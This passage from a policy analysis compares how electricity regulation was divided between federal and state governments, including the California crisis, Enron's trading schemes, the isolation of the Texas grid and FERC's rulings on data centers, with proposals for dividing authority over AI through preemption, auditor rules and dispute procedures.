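Even that has not made the waivers secure. The first Trump administration withdrew part of one in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in 2025 Congress passed resolutions revoking several others. California challenged those resolutions in court. An AI waiver could still be useful for a product rule that is easy to undo, but it would be a poor basis for a rule that required developers to invest for years.

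### A joint board for AI

A joint board would be most useful for technical questions that both governments have to answer, such as how to test whether a chatbot handles suicidal users safely. Hung proposes a looser arrangement in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that publishes voluntary AI guidance, would coordinate technical standards while the states built legal rules around them. This arrangement would be easier to create than a board, but states would have no vote on the standards.

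The telephone board is a better model than Section 209. Congress could require the federal agency to refer certain questions to the board, give the board a deadline, and make the agency explain in writing why it rejects any recommendation. The board would need its own technical staff, because state members who relied entirely on federal experts could do little more than approve their conclusions. Some members would need security clearances if the board dealt with weapons risks, which is a good reason to start with consumer safety, where most of the evidence is public and the states have more experience.

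The board's membership would be harder to settle than it was for telephones. Every state has a utility commission, and the commissions' national association nominates members of the telephone board. No state has an equivalent agency for AI, so the work falls to attorneys general, privacy regulators, insurance departments and others. Congress could let each governor name one official and have those officials elect the board's state members, with seats reserved for states that have AI laws and for states that don't. Without the second group, the board would tend to favor stricter rules, and states that preferred light regulation would have little reason to accept its advice.

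Rubenstein expects any large cooperative program for AI to be politically out of reach for some time but thinks smaller ones are feasible. Having states enforce a few specific federal duties is probably the easiest place to begin, because their attorneys general already do similar work and no new agency is needed.

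## Preventing gaps and forum shopping

Sharing authority helps when both governments want to regulate something, but electricity has also had gaps in which neither government acted. The Attleboro gap existed because nobody had the legal power to set the price. In most later cases, a regulator had the power but used it too late, or companies arranged their affairs to come under a weaker rule. Forum shopping means arranging a business or lawsuit to come under a preferred regulator or court. Dividing authority over AI could produce the same failures, and some AI companies have already tried to choose their rules.

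### California's frozen retail prices

*Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen 2001), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how California restructured its electricity industry in 1996. The state froze retail prices for customers of its three large private utilities until 2002, or until each utility had recovered certain old investments. It made the utilities sell many of their power plants and buy replacement power in new short-term auctions. State regulators also kept them from signing most long-term contracts. Wholesale prices looked likely to fall because the western states had about 20 percent more generating capacity than they needed.

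By the summer of 2000, hot weather, economic growth and low rivers had used up that surplus. The utilities had generally paid less than $40 per megawatt-hour in the spring of 1998, but the monthly average passed $250 by the end of 2000. If the frozen retail price left a utility $60 to spend on each megawatt-hour, it lost $190 on each one it bought at $250, and it still had to serve all its customers. According to press reports, the three utilities had lost a combined $12 billion to $14 billion by early 2001. The largest, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), filed for bankruptcy that April with claimed debts of $8.9 billion.

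California could change the retail price, but only FERC could limit the wholesale prices that generators charged. In August 2000 San Diego Gas & Electric asked FERC to cap those prices. FERC refused and opened an investigation, according to a federal appeals court (Ninth Circuit, 2016). In December FERC imposed limits that sellers could exceed in some circumstances. Rolling blackouts followed in January and March. On June 19, 2001, almost ten months after refusing San Diego's request, FERC extended price caps to all the western states. By then California had authorized $13 billion in bonds to buy power itself and had signed contracts lasting up to 20 years. Market prices soon fell below the contract prices.

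It is hard to say how much an earlier federal cap would have helped. From June to November 2001, western utilities resold power for about $35 per megawatt-hour, far below the $92 cap, and FERC's staff attributed the low prices to ample supply and low demand. NBER's *California's Failed Electric Power Industry Reforms*, a summary of work by economist Paul Joskow, also lists cheaper natural gas and conservation among the causes of the price drop. But it credits FERC's program with bringing idle plants back into service. A cap can therefore lower prices without being reached, because it reduces what owners gain by keeping plants out of the market.

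The state's own choices also made the crisis worse. San Diego's price freeze had ended in 1999, so customers there briefly paid market prices. When the price doubled, they cut their use by 2.2 to 7.6 percent, depending on the hour. The legislature froze San Diego's prices again in September 2000. The March 2001 blackouts cut off about 5 percent of California's homes and businesses, so even a small saving statewide might have prevented some of the blackouts.

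Rossi (2002) argues in *The Electrical Deregulation Fiasco* that narrow interests can capture state politics more easily than national politics, so the division of authority between governments affects the quality of the rules. His argument explains some of what went wrong in California's state government. But FERC had approved the state's plan and then refused the cap, so giving the federal government more power would not by itself have prevented the crisis.

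### Preemption before the federal rules exist

AI would have a similar gap if a federal law stopped states from regulating and the responsible agency then did little. Bullock sees this risk in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which would leave the Commerce Department to set the minimum quality of safety plans and the rules for auditors. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If the department took two years to write those rules, two of the three years of preemption would pass without them. Bullock still sees value in giving the department these powers, because a later shift in politics could lead officials to use them.

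His concern is a prediction, since no federal AI law of this kind exists, but a similar gap has occurred in food labeling. Congress displaced Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food in July 2016, and companies did not have to follow the federal standard until January 2022, so neither government required a label for more than five years. The nearest AI case is California's election deepfake law, which Section 230 displaced without putting a federal rule in its place.

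A federal government without a suitable statute may also act abruptly. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He criticizes the government for improvising with powers Congress had not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process. A company could therefore face months of federal inaction and then a sudden ban, with no state rules in the meantime.

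An agency's decision not to regulate does not always displace state law. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over a boat motor without a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to. The federal boating statute had a clause displacing some state rules, but the Court held that it did not cover common-law suits. The June draft would also preserve common-law suits, but it would displace state rules on model development whether or not a federal agency had acted.

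Congress wrote a better clause for chemicals in 2016. It overrides most state restrictions on a chemical only when the Environmental Protection Agency finishes regulating it or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk. States must also pause new restrictions while the agency evaluates a high-priority chemical, but the pause ends if the agency misses its deadline. An AI law could work the same way, topic by topic. A federal rule on incident reports would displace state rules on the same topic, but state audit rules would remain in force until a federal audit rule took effect.

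### Power that left California and came back

During the summer of 2000, California's grid operator lowered the price cap in its last-minute market from $750 per megawatt-hour to $500 and then to $250. The cap did not cover neighboring states, so traders had a reason to sell there instead. Rampton, a writer for PR Watch, quotes an Enron memo that describes buying power for $250 and selling it outside the state for $1,200.

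Such a price was probably unusual. The California ISO, the grid operator, found in its *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) that prices at nearby trading hubs rarely exceeded California's and fell whenever it lowered its cap. Still, exports from May to October 2000 were about 200 percent higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999, according to FERC's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003).

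Traders called a more elaborate version "ricochet", and others called it "megawatt laundering". With invented prices, it worked like this:

1. A trader buys 100 megawatt-hours in California's day-ahead auction for $200 each.
2. The trader schedules them for export to a utility in Oregon, which charges $10 each for its help.
3. The next day California runs short. Its grid operator makes emergency purchases, which the cap doesn't cover, and buys the power back for $400 each.

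The trader makes $190 on each megawatt-hour, or $19,000, and California has no more power than before.

The two investigations reached different conclusions about how profitable this was. FERC's staff thought the emergency purchases were typically priced above the cap, while the California ISO found that they rarely were until gas prices soared in late November. In the first week of December, ten companies and public bodies may have made close to $10 million this way. The estimate is probably low because it leaves out deals in which one company handled the export and another the import. FERC's staff found no evidence that Enron's schemes caused the blackouts.

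The ten included the city of Los Angeles's utility and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, both largely outside FERC's rate regulation. California cities and their agencies also owned or controlled most of the power lines these trades needed. The traders were therefore crossing the boundaries of both the grid operator's market and FERC's authority over companies.

Utilities also exploited differences between markets. PG&E could buy power in the day-ahead auction or wait for the last-minute market, where the cap applied. On August 26, 2000, PG&E expected to need 9,060 megawatts between noon and 1 p.m. but bought only 3,813 the day before. The operator, which had designed the last-minute market to supply less than 5 percent of demand, had to find thousands of megawatts at short notice.

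Regional caps removed most of the gain from moving power across the border. In 2005 Congress also banned manipulation of electricity markets and let FERC impose penalties of up to $1 million a day. A western price cap stayed in place for more than two decades after the crisis. RTO Insider's *FERC Eliminates Western 'Soft' Price Cap* (2026) reports that FERC dropped it because new markets and broader powers have improved its monitoring. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Rescinds the Longstanding Western Electricity Coordinating Council's Soft Price Cap*, FERC also concluded that the burden of the paperwork had come to outweigh the cap's benefits.

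### Moving AI work to escape a rule

A model's parameters cross borders more easily than electricity. Developers already choose training sites mainly for land and power. xAI, for example, built its largest data center in Memphis, Tennessee. A state rule that covered only training inside the state would be easy to avoid. There is no public evidence that any developer has moved its training to escape a state law. California's SB 53 puts no condition on where a developer trains.

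A federal law limited to training inside the United States would have the same weakness, because a company could train abroad and bring the finished model home. The EU avoids the problem by covering any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Likewise, the western price caps worked because they applied on both sides of California's border.

A large developer could attempt a version of the ricochet trade by passing a model to a small affiliate, which would fine-tune it and sell the result. Under the June draft, the affiliate would be the new version's developer and would have none of the draft's frontier safety duties if its revenue was below $50 million. The large developer would still have duties for the original model, so the maneuver would work only if the new version was more dangerous than the original. A law can block it by counting affiliated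 companies' revenue together, as SB 53 does when it identifies the largest developers.

Another prediction is that companies could move a task across the development line, much as PG&E moved its purchases between markets. If Ohio required makers of school tutors to keep a record of the instructions they give the model about minors, the firm behind the homework tutor could instead train the same behavior into the model and argue that Ohio's rule regulated development. Ohio could still regulate how the finished tutor treats children, so the firm would escape only the recordkeeping.

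Developers have already moved some computation from training to use, though for technical reasons. Since 2024 they have improved many models by letting them compute for longer before answering. A federal threshold based only on the computing power used in training would not count this added computation.

### The Texas utilities that stayed inside the state

For decades, the main utilities in Texas had an informal agreement not to send power across state lines, which kept them out of interstate commerce and so outside federal authority. But Central and South West Corporation, a holding company, owned utilities in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana. The public radio station KUT (2022) explains that a 1935 federal law required such companies to link their utilities physically. If Central and South West didn't, the government could break it up.

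On May 4, 1976, West Texas Utilities sent power from Vernon, Texas, to Altus, Oklahoma, for a few hours. The episode became known as the Midnight Connection. Other Texas utilities feared that any link to a system with an interstate connection would put them under federal authority too. KERA News (2022) reports that Houston Lighting and Texas Utilities disconnected from the rest of the grid, while San Antonio and Austin stayed connected to West Texas.

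The utilities had made their grid less reliable to avoid a regulator, and neither the state nor the federal government would order them to reconnect. The Public Utility Commission of Texas encouraged reconnection but advised each utility to follow guidelines that would keep it outside federal jurisdiction. The federal commission decided that it had no jurisdiction to order reconnection, and utilities challenged that ruling in the D.C. Circuit.

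In 1978, Congress gave FERC new powers to order connections. FERC's *Order Requiring Interconnection and Wheeling, and Approving Settlement* (1981) ended the dispute by requiring links between Texas and its neighbors. It also specified that complying would not bring the Texas utilities under FERC's general authority. The links carry direct current, which lets operators control how much power crosses, so the grids remain separate.

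Some companies can still choose which grid they sell to, and therefore which regulator oversees their sales. Baker Institute's *Connecting Past and Future* counts 19 generators that can deliver power to either the Texas grid or the eastern one, though not to both at once. They make up less than 4 percent of the Texas grid's capacity. Texas avoids California's problem of two regulators setting related prices because its state commission regulates both wholesale and retail sales on the Texas grid.

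Having a single regulator didn't prevent a disaster in Texas in February 2021, when freezing weather shut down power plants and gas supplies. More than 4 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The Texas grid's small links to neighboring grids limited how much help could come from outside, although some of those grids were short of power too. Federal staff had recommended that plants prepare for cold weather after a freeze in 2011. FERC had authority over the Texas grid's reliability, but neither it nor the state had made such preparation mandatory before the 2021 storm.

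An AI company can withdraw from a state or country more easily than a utility can disconnect its lines, and some have. In 2020 Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, told a court that it was canceling the accounts of its customers in Illinois, where it faced lawsuits under a strict biometric privacy law. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a model that handles images as well as text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

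Withdrawing from Illinois did not free Clearview from other states' laws. A company could escape federal AI authority only if Congress wrote the statute as narrowly as the Federal Power Act, which covers transmission and wholesale sales "in interstate commerce". Congress could instead cover models "in or affecting" interstate commerce, which would probably include a model that a company trained and sold entirely in Texas.

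### How AI companies have tried to choose their rules

In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state safety rules if they joined the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53, which he signed the next month, contains a narrower provision that lets a state agency accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's. Meta refused to sign the EU code, which is voluntary, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

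Utah and Texas offer regulatory sandboxes, which relax some state rules while a company tests an AI product. Utah made its first sandbox agreement with ElizaChat, which offers a mental health chatbot for teenagers. This shows that companies use sandboxes, but not that they choose a state in order to get one. A sandbox relaxes only that state's laws, so a company that tests a chatbot in Utah gets no relief from Ohio's laws.

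Companies gain much more from forum shopping when they can operate in every state under one state's rules. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its limit on rates, and Citibank moved its credit card business there. If Congress let an AI company satisfy every state by complying with the law of its home state, states would have a similar reason to compete for AI companies by being lenient. None of the main federal bills includes such a home-state rule.

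AI companies have also chosen where to sue. In August 2025 xAI and its sister company X sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, although none of the four had its headquarters there. The judge kept the case but dryly encouraged the companies to move their headquarters there. It was an antitrust dispute, so it is limited evidence about regulation. xAI had less choice of court when it challenged state AI laws, and it sued Colorado, California and Minnesota in federal courts in those states.

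### Auditors that developers choose

Even when a developer can't choose its regulator, it may be able to choose its auditors. Illinois's audit law lets developers pick and pay their auditors, which Bullock expects to cause a "race to the bottom". The law requires only "generally accepted" standards and "demonstrated competence", and gives no agency explicit power to define either term. Bullock thinks only the uncertain prospect of a later lawsuit would discourage a developer from hiring a lenient auditor.

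No AI audits under the law exist yet to test this, but an experiment in Gujarat, India, supports him. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Economists working with the state's regulator found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants breaking the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers then assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more accurately, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

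The June draft's licensing system would address some of the same weaknesses, and the Commerce Department would write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest. But the draft's shield against most lawsuits over a catastrophe would remove much of the one check that Bullock thought Illinois would have. The quality of audits would then depend almost entirely on the department. Factories are easier to audit than AI models, because an inspector can measure a factory's smoke again the next day.

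### Price squeezes and trapped costs

The last group of failures arose because one regulator set a company's costs and another set its prices, or those of its competitors.

Arkansas Power & Light sold wholesale power to the city of Conway, Arkansas, and competed with the city for industrial customers. In the 1970s it asked the federal commission for a higher wholesale price. Suppose the city paid 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and spent half a cent on delivery, while the company offered factories a retail price of 3.3 cents. The city would have to charge at least 3.5 cents, so it would lose the factories. This is called a price squeeze, and it can happen even when each price looks reasonable to the regulator that approved it.

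The federal commission refused to consider the complaint because it had no authority over retail prices. In *FPC v. Conway Corp.* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the commission had to consider it. The commission still couldn't change the retail price, but it could usually choose from a range of reasonable wholesale prices. If the range in the example ran from 2.7 to 3 cents, the commission could choose 2.7, and the city could sell at 3.2.

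Nantahala Power & Light, in North Carolina, had the opposite problem. The aluminum company Alcoa owned Nantahala and a sister company that supplied Alcoa's own plant, and the two shared a supply of cheap power. FERC found that Nantahala should receive 22.5 percent of it, but North Carolina's commission set retail prices as though the share were 24.5 percent. If the supply were 1 million megawatt-hours and replacement power cost $20 more per megawatt-hour, Nantahala would have to spend an extra $400,000 that it could not collect from anyone because the two regulators used different shares.

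In *Nantahala Power & Light Co. v. Thornburg* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the state had to use FERC's figure. The state was legitimately worried that Alcoa was favoring its own plant, but FERC had already decided that question. The Court left room for a state to stop a utility from passing on the cost of power to customers if the utility should have bought cheaper power elsewhere.

No government sets the price of access to AI models, so AI has no exact equivalent of either case. But AI developers do compete with their customers. In June 2025 Anthropic, which sells its own coding tool, sharply cut the direct access to its models it gave Windsurf, a maker of coding software, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A company in Windsurf's position has no regulator like the one in *Conway* to turn to. Since a 2009 Supreme Court decision, it also can't bring a price-squeeze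 claim under federal antitrust law unless the supplier already had an antitrust duty to sell to it.

Trapped responsibility is a more likely problem than trapped costs. Suppose Ohio holds the tutor firm liable for a fault that came from training, and federal law prevents the state from regulating the training. The firm can't see or fix the fault, and its contract may stop it from recovering its losses from the developer. Businesses already pay for chatbot errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong advice about a discounted fare. But nobody has yet reported a case in which a federal-state boundary left a business liable for a fault it couldn't fix.

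Both Supreme Court decisions suggest partial remedies. As in *Conway*, a federal agency could be required to consider how its rules affect companies further down the supply chain. The EU AI Act already requires developers to tell businesses that build on their models what the models can and can't do. As in *Nantahala*, a state could be required to accept a federal finding on the exact question the agency decided, such as whether a model passed a weapons test. The state should not have to accept that finding as proof that an AI tutor built on the model is safe for children.

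### Drafting safeguards and their costs

- Make preemption on each topic begin only when a federal rule on that topic is in force. Companies would have to follow varying state rules while the agency works, and the agency might issue a weak rule just to displace the states.
- Let a state petition the agency to act, and allow the state's own rule to take effect if the agency misses a deadline. Some state rules would then last only a few months, and the agency would spend staff time on petitions.
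- Displace state duties only for companies that have federal duties on the same subject. Smaller developers would lose the national uniformity that supporters of preemption say they need most.
- Cover every model that a company offers or uses in the United States, wherever it trained the model, and count affiliates together. Some foreign developers might withhold their models, and American officials would struggle to check work done abroad.
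- Have the agency assign auditors, pay them from fees on developers and recheck some of their work. Audits would probably cost more and take longer, and there may not be enough qualified auditors at first.
- Require developers to give deployers the test results they need to meet state law. Developers would have to disclose some trade secrets, and the agency would have to withhold details that could help someone misuse a model.

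## Deciding who settles disputes and when the line is redrawn

However carefully Congress drafts these safeguards, states and federal agencies will sometimes interpret them differently. Electricity law has a well-established but slow procedure for settling these disputes. Adjusting the line between federal and state authority when the industry changes has been harder, as regulators are now finding with requests to connect AI data centers to the grid.

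### How an electricity dispute reaches a final ruling

Most disputes begin at FERC, which first decides whether it has authority over the matter. A state or company that loses must ask FERC within 30 days to reconsider. If FERC doesn't answer within another 30 days, the loser can treat the silence as a refusal and appeal to the D.C. Circuit or the federal appeals court for the utility's region. The judges accept FERC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The Supreme Court can review the result but usually declines.

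A dispute over a state's own program usually starts with a trial judge. Power companies sued Maryland over its contract, and New York and Illinois over their nuclear payments, without going to FERC first. After hearing arguments in the Illinois case, the appeals judges asked FERC for its opinion. FERC and the Justice Department replied that the payments did not interfere with the federal auctions, and the judges ruled for the state.

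| Dispute | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Colton's power | City's request to the federal commission, 1958 | Supreme Court, March 1964 | About 6 years |
| Opening transmission lines to competitors | FERC order, April 1996 | Supreme Court, March 2002 | Almost 6 years |
| Paying customers to use less power | FERC order, March 2011 | Supreme Court, January 2016 | Almost 5 years |
| Maryland's power plant contract | State order, April 2012 | Supreme Court, April 2016 | 4 years |
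| New York's nuclear payments | State order, August 2016 | Supreme Court declined the case, April 2019 | Under 3 years |
| Batteries on local wires | FERC order, February 2018 | D.C. Circuit, July 2020 | About 2½ years |

Delays this long would be a serious problem for an AI law that expires. If a dispute over the three-year preemption clause in the June 2026 House draft lasted as long as the one over paying customers to use less power, it would end almost two years after the clause expired.

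In practice, the outcome would depend on what happened while the case was pending. The appeals court that struck down FERC's payments in 2014 put its ruling on hold pending Supreme Court review, so stores and factories kept collecting the money. If an AI clause lasted three years, the first trial judge's decision on whether to block a state law might stand for most of that time. Congress could reduce this problem by sending all such cases to one appeals court with a deadline, and by specifying whether the state law stays in force in the meantime.

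### How much weight judges give the agency

For forty years, under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that they had to do so even when the agency was interpreting the limits of its own authority.

The Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for federal observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not specify who would pay for them in that fishery. The lower courts had deferred to the agency's reading. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

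FERC still has discretion over rates, because the Federal Power Act requires them to be "just and reasonable" and the Supreme Court recognized that Congress sometimes uses words like "reasonable" to give an agency discretion on purpose. But courts no longer defer to FERC on whether a sale is wholesale or retail, since that is a question about what the Act means. The 2016 ruling on paying customers to use less power would probably survive, because the Court found FERC's authority clear without relying on deference.

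FERC can also lose in court on questions unrelated to the federal-state line. In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected FERC's refusal to change the results of an auction that had raised electricity rates. FERC had relied on a ruling by another appeals court, the Third Circuit, but the D.C. Circuit did not consider that ruling a sound basis for denying relief, according to Bloomberg Law's *FERC Capacity Auction Orders for Energy Prices Slashed on Appeal* (2026).

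If drafters want a federal agency's opinion to count when a state and a developer disagree about what "development" means, they should write that power into the statute. Otherwise judges will treat the agency's opinion as just another argument.

### Connecting data centers to the grid

The 1935 Act leaves unclear who controls the connection of a very large customer to the high-voltage grid. A data center that buys power for its own use is a retail customer, so states regulate its service. But the largest data centers connect directly to transmission lines, which FERC regulates. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them.

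On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write a national rule by April 30, 2026, for connecting customers that use more than 20 megawatts. He admitted that FERC "has not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections" in the past (McGuireWoods, 2025), but thought such connections fell squarely within its authority. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine titled its 2025 piece on the plan *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections*.

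Wright acted under a rarely used section of a 1977 statute that lets the energy secretary propose a rule but leaves the decision to FERC. In January 2018, during Trump's first term, FERC unanimously rejected a proposal under the same section that would have favored coal and nuclear plants.

The legal argument for the states was that connecting a retail customer is part of retail service. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, also thought a federal takeover would be bad policy. Utility Dive quoted him warning FERC not "to pre-empt the states in a rush to interconnect data centers". He said data centers were adding demand far faster than anyone could build power plants to supply them. State utility commissions sent FERC a list of what they were already doing about large customers.

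FERC first dealt with a narrower case, data centers built beside power plants and wired directly to them. PJM's rules were unclear about what these customers should pay for using the grid. Transmission line owners argued that the customers depend on the grid even if they rarely draw power from it. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings* (2025) reports the owners' estimate that a 480-megawatt data center near Chicago could avoid about $121 million a year in charges, which would cost a typical household there about $26 more a year.

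In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer these customers four kinds of transmission service, including cheaper options for data centers that can limit how much power they draw from the grid. But FERC declined to decide whether it had authority over connecting the retail customers to the grid. In April 2026 it rejected PJM's first attempt to carry out the order, according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*. Two months later it largely upheld its December decision, which opponents can now challenge in court, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

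FERC let the April 30 deadline for the national rule pass, promising to act later. On June 18 it sent separate orders to all six grid operators under its jurisdiction, giving them 60 days to defend their rules for large customers or propose new ones. The PJM order, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), covers customers of 50 megawatts or more, rather than the 20 Wright proposed.

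For a 200-megawatt data center in Ohio, the June order would divide authority like this:

- FERC regulates how PJM and the line owners study whether the grid can carry the extra power and what upgrades it needs, because the cost of upgrades goes into transmission rates.
- Ohio regulates the price and terms of the data center's power, decides which companies may sell to it, and controls where the owner may build.
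- FERC left open whether it could regulate other parts of the connection.

The order was less than the administration had wanted, though Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that FERC was keeping the operators on a "short leash". Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, described the separate orders as a strategy, since they went only to companies that FERC already regulated and states would find them harder to challenge than a national rule. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM did not address who would pay for grid upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

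Matthew Christiansen, the lawyer who had defended the bright line in the Harvard Law Review, thought the June orders left state authority intact. He told Bloomberg Law (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*) that legal problems were more likely to arise from whatever the grid operators proposed.

He was right within four months. In August, PJM filed a plan to deal with a looming shortage of power plants, after its latest auction bought almost 5 percent less capacity than the region needed. In a shortage, PJM would first cut off new customers of 50 megawatts or more that had not arranged new power supplies of their own. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, objecting that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (order quoted in an investor newsletter, Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of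 a Shortage*). It also thought the plan might discriminate unfairly (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

FERC kept only the 50-megawatt definition and a registry of large customers. It largely left states to decide whom to cut off, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). But 13 states and the District of Columbia share PJM's grid, so a state that protects its data centers in a shortage could leave less power for its neighbors. PJM may file a new plan. Since FERC objected to placing duties directly on retail customers, PJM might do better to place them on the utilities that serve those customers.

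On November 16, the grid operators answered the June orders. PJM now wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Opponents have 30 days to respond, so FERC is unlikely to rule before the new year. More than a year after Wright's request, nobody has decided whether FERC can regulate the whole connection. Bloomberg Government's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling* predicts that any solution will end up in court.

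Still, FERC took no more than two months to rule on PJM's plan to cut off customers, far less time than the courts took in the cases in the table. It also declined some of the authority the administration had offered. A drafter can't assume every agency would do that. FERC had earlier claimed broad authority over open transmission lines, demand response and batteries, and won each time.

### Who would decide for AI

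The 2026 House bills provide no equivalent procedure for AI. The Commerce Department would write rules for developers, while judges would decide which state laws the statute displaced. Trial judges could read the same clause differently, and the disagreement could last until the Supreme Court took a case. Companies and states would also have no quick way to learn whether a proposed state law was valid.

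Congress has sometimes had an agency settle these disputes. Under the federal law on transporting hazardous materials, a company or state can ask the Transportation Department whether federal law displaces a particular state rule. The applicant must then wait for the decision, or for 180 days to pass, before suing over the same question. An AI law could copy this. Ohio, for example, could ask whether it may require chatbot companies to train their self-harm filters in a certain way, and within about six months it would have an answer or be free to sue.

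California's meal and rest breaks for truck drivers show the danger of an agency reversing its view of its power to block state law. State law gives drivers breaks that federal rules don't require. The federal trucking agency can block some state safety rules that are stricter than its own. In 2008 it decided that this power did not cover the California breaks, because they were part of a general labor law. In 2018, under a new administration and at the industry's request, it decided the opposite, though the statute had not changed in a way that explained the switch. A federal appeals court upheld the new decision in 2021, deferring to the agency's reading. After *Loper Bright*, judges would have to choose the better reading themselves, which should make such reversals less common.

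The independence of whoever settles disputes also matters. FERC has five commissioners with staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The commerce secretary, by contrast, serves in the president's cabinet, and one who had publicly supported a campaign against state AI laws could not easily rule in a state's favor. FERC's independence has limits, since in February 2025 President Trump ordered it and similar agencies to submit their major rules for White House review. A multimember commission for AI would cost more and take longer to set up, but states would have more reason to trust its decisions.

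### Moving the line without Congress

Trump's executive order of December 2025 was meant to reduce the states' role using powers that federal agencies already had. It relied on lawsuits, grant money and action by two regulators, none of which has yet displaced a state AI law.

The Justice Department's task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but it needs an existing federal rule that the law violates. No judge has ruled on its argument against Colorado. The state's legislature replaced the law after xAI sued, but it had already postponed the law once in 2025, so the lawsuit doesn't fully explain the change.

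The order also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and, as far as the law allowed, withhold part of a $42 billion broadband program from the states on the list. Congress created the program in 2021 to connect homes to the internet, and the statute sets no conditions on state AI laws. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without Congress's permission. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 also makes it hard to argue that Congress wanted broadband money used this way. The threat may have discouraged some bills, but Illinois still passed its frontier safety law.

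The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was assigned to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It would have to show that its authority over communication by wire and radio covers what a developer publishes about a model. Courts have been strict about the limits of the FCC's authority. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC could not bar states from regulating internet providers where it had disclaimed its own power to regulate. In January 2025 another appeals court applied *Loper Bright* to strike down the FCC's later attempt to regulate those providers. The FCC will have a harder time establishing authority over AI models than it did over internet service.

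The order also called for the preemption statement that the FTC proposed in July. The theory was that a state that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers, for instance to reduce bias, may be forcing it to deceive customers. The Supreme Court gave little weight to a similar agency claim of preemption in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug had sued the manufacturer over its warning label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declared that its approval of a label displaced such lawsuits. The Court disagreed, explaining that agencies have "no special authority to pronounce on pre-emption absent delegation by Congress". Unlike the FDA, the FTC asked for public comment on its preemption claim, but Congress has not delegated it the power to decide preemption either.

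Export controls proved much more powerful, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, and a company that sells to the general public cannot easily check each user's citizenship. Anthropic has since begun selling newer versions of Fable. Developers have few ways to contest such an order because the 2018 statute behind most export controls exempts the government's decisions from ordinary court review.

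This action displaced no state law, but it took effect after development, when most of the federal proposals would give states authority. If Congress drew the line at development but left the export statute unchanged, the president could still remove a finished model from homes and schools across the country. A drafter who wants the line to bind the federal government too should specify when officials may use export controls against a model's domestic release, and let the company appeal.

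### Dividing authority one step at a time

Congress could also wait to draw a complete line. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) argues that federal and state authority over a new technology should develop over years, with Congress displacing narrow groups of state laws after it has seen how they work. Bullock believes the United States has always divided authority over important technologies this way.

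Electricity is one of Bullock's main examples. When companies began powering homes in the 1880s, the power had to come from a few miles away at most, and cities did most of the regulating. As alternating current let plants serve customers farther away, states began to take over in 1907. Congress stepped in only in 1935, when well over half of American homes already had electricity. Bullock asks readers to imagine an early moratorium on state electricity laws, which would have left federal officials licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

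He makes a similar point about aircraft. A few years after the first flight, nobody could have sensibly decided who should regulate airport noise, because modern airports did not exist. The 1978 airline statute came after decades of regulation, and it let states keep their rules on matters such as lost luggage and airport zoning.

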